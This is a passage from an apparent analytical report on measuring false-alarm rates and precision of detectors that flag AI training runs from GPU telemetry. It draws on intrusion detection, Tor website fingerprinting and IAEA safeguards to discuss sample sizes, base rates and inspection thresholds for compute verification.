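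There is some evidence that errors cluster by program. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings of permitted work, his detector flagged every prefill window, and collecting more prefill windows would not have changed the result.

The error rate per job is the right one for planning an inspector's week. If the detector misclassifies only one program in 300, but that program is a weather model that accounts for a fifth of the site's jobs, a fifth of the jobs will set off the alarm. The error rate per program, or per workload if settings also matter, is the right one for judging how the detector will perform on new programs. Ten thousand windows of one simulation then count as a single observation.

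### What a short list can prove

Suppose that the detector misreads a share p of all non-training programs. If a researcher draws n programs at random, the chance that the detector gets every one of them right is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n.

Rahman and Tajdari's collection has only 16 to 19 workloads without machine learning, so even after a perfect score the upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be 15–17%. With a false-alarm rate of 15% and a base rate of one in a hundred, Bayes' rule gives a precision of 6%. A perfect score on 19 programs is therefore compatible with any precision from 6% to 100%.

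The test used 26,496 windows, but the effective sample could be much smaller if windows from the same program tend to be misclassified together. If perhaps 12,000 of the windows were not training and each were an independent observation, the 3.06% false-alarm rate would be accurate to about 0.3 percentage points. The collection has 40 inference workloads and at least 16 without machine learning. If errors affect whole programs, misclassifying just under two of those 56 would produce the same 3.06%. With two errors in 56, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 11%.

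The same calculation gives a bound on misses. If a detector caught all 34 undisguised training workloads, it could still miss up to 8% of others like them.

To show that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a researcher needs to test about 3,000 non-training programs without a false alarm. The rate has to be about that low for half of all alarms to be correct when one job in a thousand is training. With one false alarm, the researcher needs about 4,700 programs, and with two, about 6,300.

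The programs must also be a random sample of those the detector will monitor, with popular programs appearing as often as they do in practice. A list of programs that researchers know how to run is not a random sample, however long it is. Drawing jobs from a site's own log comes much closer, though one busy user can fill the log with repeats of the same code. Someone also has to identify each job, and at Indiana University that took a panel of specialists.

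A single site may not have 3,000 programs to sample. Indiana's GPUs ran about 300 non-AI applications. A verifier could test the detector on all of them, and would then need a statistical bound only for programs that arrive later.

### Lessons from computer security

People who look for break-ins in computer logs faced this problem long before anyone tried to detect AI training. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined an installation with a few dozen users and one security officer. Each day its computers write a million log records, and there are two attempted break-ins, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. He therefore grouped the records in tens, which gives 100,000 events a day, two of them attempted break-ins.

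With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms would be real if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58% would be real if it caught only 70% of them. But at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer would get 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. A rate of 3.06% would produce about 3,060 false alarms a day.

Axelsson found no experiments on how security officers respond to false alarms, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators would have lost trust in a device by the time half its alarms were false. He also mentions advice, known since at least 1948, that a burglar should tackle an alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to hearing it go off by mistake. False alarms from a training detector can likewise lead staff to ignore an alarm about a real run.

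He then compared his requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. A few came close to what he needed, though he was unsure how well they would perform in the field.

In an evaluation for DARPA, the US military research agency, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the systems, but false alarms did not increase. Axelsson suspected that this was because the organisers had changed the attacks between the fitting and test data but left the ordinary background traffic unchanged. Both of the main GPU studies likewise vary the training runs much more than the workloads that a detector should not flag.

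Intrusion detection is in one respect harder than detecting training runs, because a break-in might touch ten log records in a million, while a large training run fills every window on thousands of GPUs for weeks. Axelsson admitted that by fixing his unit at ten records, he avoided the question of how much data a detector needs before it can fairly be said to have missed something. That question is just as open for GPU jobs. More than twenty years later, Erbacher wrote in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) that the fallacy "remains in effect" and that people still have no clear idea how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

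Website fingerprinting is closer in method to reading GPU telemetry. The Tor network hides which websites a person visits by passing encrypted traffic through three relays. An attacker who can't read the traffic can still record the timing and direction of its packets and use them to try to recognise the page. Researchers call a test of this attack "closed world" if users visit only pages on the attacker's list, and "open world" if they can visit any page.

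*RegulaTor* (2020), which proposes a defence against website fingerprinting attacks, says accuracy is a sufficient score in the closed world. It says false positives could outnumber true positives in the open world, where precision becomes much more useful. *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (2018) reports that earlier work found attacks would generally fail in a large open world unless they were precise.

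In 2022, Cherubin and colleagues tried a website fingerprinting attack on real Tor users' traffic. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, 2026) reports that accuracy was substantially lower than in laboratory tests and that the attack worked only for small sets of pages. It attributes part of this result to the design of the experiment. Cherubin's team trained its classifier on traffic from the last relay, where an observer can see only the website and not the page, and then tested it at the first relay, where the timing is different.

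Shadbeh and colleagues recorded all their data at the first relay. They loaded about a hundred chosen pages themselves and used unlabelled traffic from real people as the background. Their best classifier had a detection rate of 92.2% and a precision of 95.6%, so a poor result in the field does not rule out a better one later.

That precision comes from a test in which 9% of page loads were on the attacker's list. The two figures imply a false-positive rate of at most 0.42%, a seventh of Rahman and Tajdari's. But the team had picked pages that hardly anyone visits, to avoid mislabelling the background. They estimate that at most one ordinary visit in 10,000 would land on any of them. If an attacker used the same classifier to watch real users for those pages, with the same error rates, precision could be as low as 2%. Readers can calculate this because Shadbeh and colleagues report the base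 rate alongside the precision.

They also discarded every recording with fewer than 200 of Tor's fixed-size packets, because the smallest page on their list produced about 300. In the earlier of their two data sets, this removed 99.4% of the background recordings that remained at that stage. A classifier could have rejected those recordings on size alone, so keeping them could have cut the measured false-positive rate more than a hundredfold without making the attack any better at telling one page from another.

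Idle chips can likewise make a training detector look better than it is. In Rahman and Tajdari's collection, 34 of the 185 runs without machine learning are of idle chips.

### Watching only the largest jobs

A verifier could run the detector only on the largest jobs, because large-model training takes thousands of GPUs for weeks and few other jobs do. Suppose that 1,000 jobs a year are that large and 300 of them are training. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, now applied to whole jobs, the detector would raise 297 true alarms and 21 false ones, a precision of 93%. Limiting detection by job size is the best answer to the base-rate problem, but it depends on several assumptions.

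A verifier can safely ignore small jobs if the limit is around 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, but not under the lowest proposed limits, which a handful of GPUs could reach in a few months. A developer might also split a large run among several cloud companies. The verifier would then have to look for training among small jobs, where the base rate is probably lower. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a published proposal for catching split runs depends on each company being able to classify the work on its own GPUs.

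**Training is common among large jobs.** That seems likely in a data centre built for AI and less likely on a national supercomputer. The 30% share is an assumption, since none of the detection studies measured it. It may also be the wrong share to use, because if developers have to declare their large runs, the verifier will already know about most of the 300 and learn nothing from flagging them. Suppose that 298 are declared and two are hidden. The base rate among the 702 large jobs not declared as training is then about 0.3%. The detector would flag the two hidden runs and 21 other jobs, for a precision of about 9%.

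Nobody has tested whether the error rates carry over to large jobs. None of the GPU recordings behind those rates come from more than eight GPUs. Considering only large jobs also removes the easy cases, such as idle chips and short benchmarks, and leaves harder ones, such as climate models and chatbots serving thousands of users at once. The false-positive rate among these could be much higher than 3%.

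With a base rate of 30%, precision would still be 58% even if the false-positive rate were ten times as high, at 30.6%. But for undeclared jobs alone, precision would fall below 1%, with 214 false alarms for the two hidden runs.

**People can check the alarms.** This assumption does the most to keep the plan workable. Twenty-three investigations a year might be worthwhile to find two hidden runs, even though nine in ten lead nowhere. Axelsson's security officer would have faced more false alarms than that in a single day. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, but a verifier with a fixed staff also needs to know how many alarms there will be.

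Probably few programs can keep thousands of GPUs busy for weeks, so a verifier could test the detector on each of them in advance instead of relying on a sample. If the verifier missed one and it caused a false alarm, inspectors could add it to a list of cleared programs and recognise it the next time. Closed-set identification is well suited to recognising listed programs, as long as nobody is imitating one.

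### The price of each mistake

A stricter threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed runs, and the right balance depends on what each mistake costs and who pays.

Let a be the cost of a false alarm and b the cost of a missed run. If a job has probability p of being training, flagging it costs (1 − p) × a on average, and letting it go costs p × b. Flagging is cheaper when

p > a ÷ (a + b).

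A cloud provider that wrongly reports a customer may lose that customer. If the provider considers this as bad as missing four training runs, it should flag a job only when p is above 80%. The customer would set the threshold higher still, because a false alarm could delay its work or force it to disclose confidential code, while someone else's undetected training run does it little harm. A treaty verifier might consider one missed run as bad as 49 needless inquiries, which puts the threshold at 2%.

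The p in this rule has to be the probability at the site in question. Rahman and Tajdari describe their classifier's output as a calibrated probability, but they gave training and non-training equal weight when they fitted it. A score of 0.9 therefore means odds of 9 to 1 that a job is training where the two are equally common. Where one job in a hundred is training, the same score means odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of 8%. The treaty verifier should still flag the job, but the provider should not. To reach the provider's 80%, the score would have to be about 0.9975, roughly what a forest of 400 trees gives when all but one vote for training. Checking whether such extreme scores are well calibrated would take a lot of data.

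It would also help to know how many training runs would still be detected at a stricter threshold. Rahman and Tajdari report their two error rates at only one threshold. In a study of a newer Tor feature that splits a user's traffic between two routes, Shadbeh and colleagues fixed the false-positive rate at 0.5% and found a detection rate of 52% in one case and 88% for an attacker with a faster connection. Reporting detection rates for training runs this way, at several false-positive rates, would let a provider and a regulator each find the figure they need.

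False alarms do more harm when inspections are limited. In the 1963 test-ban talks, the United States wanted a quota of seven inspections a year, which would cover a third of the 21 false alarms in the example above. If every alarm led to an inspection, the false-positive rate among large undeclared jobs would have to be below 1% to keep false alarms alone from using up that quota.

Most alarms don't need to go that far. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and proposes rules for how long to wait before responding. A 100-day run leaves some time to wait, since a week is only 7% of it. But more telemetry of the same kind removes only the errors that vary from window to window, so if the detector consistently misclassifies a program, another week of readings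 will reinforce the mistake.

A different kind of check helps more. Suppose inspectors ask for the job's records, and this check confirms 95% of real training runs and clears 95% of false alarms. Confirmation multiplies the odds that the job is training by another 19. At a base rate of one in a thousand, a job flagged by both checks has a 38% chance of being training, up from 3% after the telemetry alone. This assumes that the two checks make mistakes on different jobs, which is plausible for telemetry and paperwork but not for two classifiers fitted on the same recordings.

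### Nuclear safeguards as a precedent

Nuclear inspectors have had to decide in advance how much certainty they want. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In the 1970s, its advisory group on safeguards, SAGSI, identified the terms in the agency's stated objective that needed numbers. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* lists the four terms: a significant quantity of material, a detection time, a detection probability and a false-alarm probability. SAGSI proposed values for them in 1977, and the agency accepted these as provisional guidelines, not requirements, for planning and evaluating inspections.

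The agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets a significant quantity at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A country with about that much material might be able to make a bomb. The time allowed for detection takes account of how long the country would need to turn the material into weapon parts, which is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel. Inspectors plan their work to reach a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given period. The probability need not be close to 100%, and the glossary's example of checking fresh fuel uses 50% for gross defects.

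If each inspection has an independent 50% chance of finding a problem, three inspections would find it 87.5% of the time. Repeated checks don't help in this way when a detector misclassifies a particular design of training run, because it would make the same error each time.

The glossary distinguishes taking a significant quantity all at once from taking small amounts that add up to one. In AI training, the second case is like splitting a run into pieces that each stay below the limit. A detection probability that applies only to single large jobs would not cover split runs.

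An agreement on AI compute could set the same four numbers: an amount of training in FLOP, a time by which the verifier must notice it, a probability of noticing and a probability of a false alarm. It would have to specify what the false-alarm probability refers to. Suppose the parties accept a 5% chance of one or more false alarms per site per year, and a site runs 700 large jobs a year that are not training. If errors on different jobs are independent, the false-positive rate per job can be no higher than about 1 in 13,600. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 41,000 independent jobs without an error. If the 700 jobs come from only 20 programs and the detector is always right or always wrong about a given program, it can be wrong about no more than about 1 program in 390. Showing this with the same confidence would take about 1,170 programs without an error, more than sixty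 times the 19 in the largest count of non-ML workloads so far.
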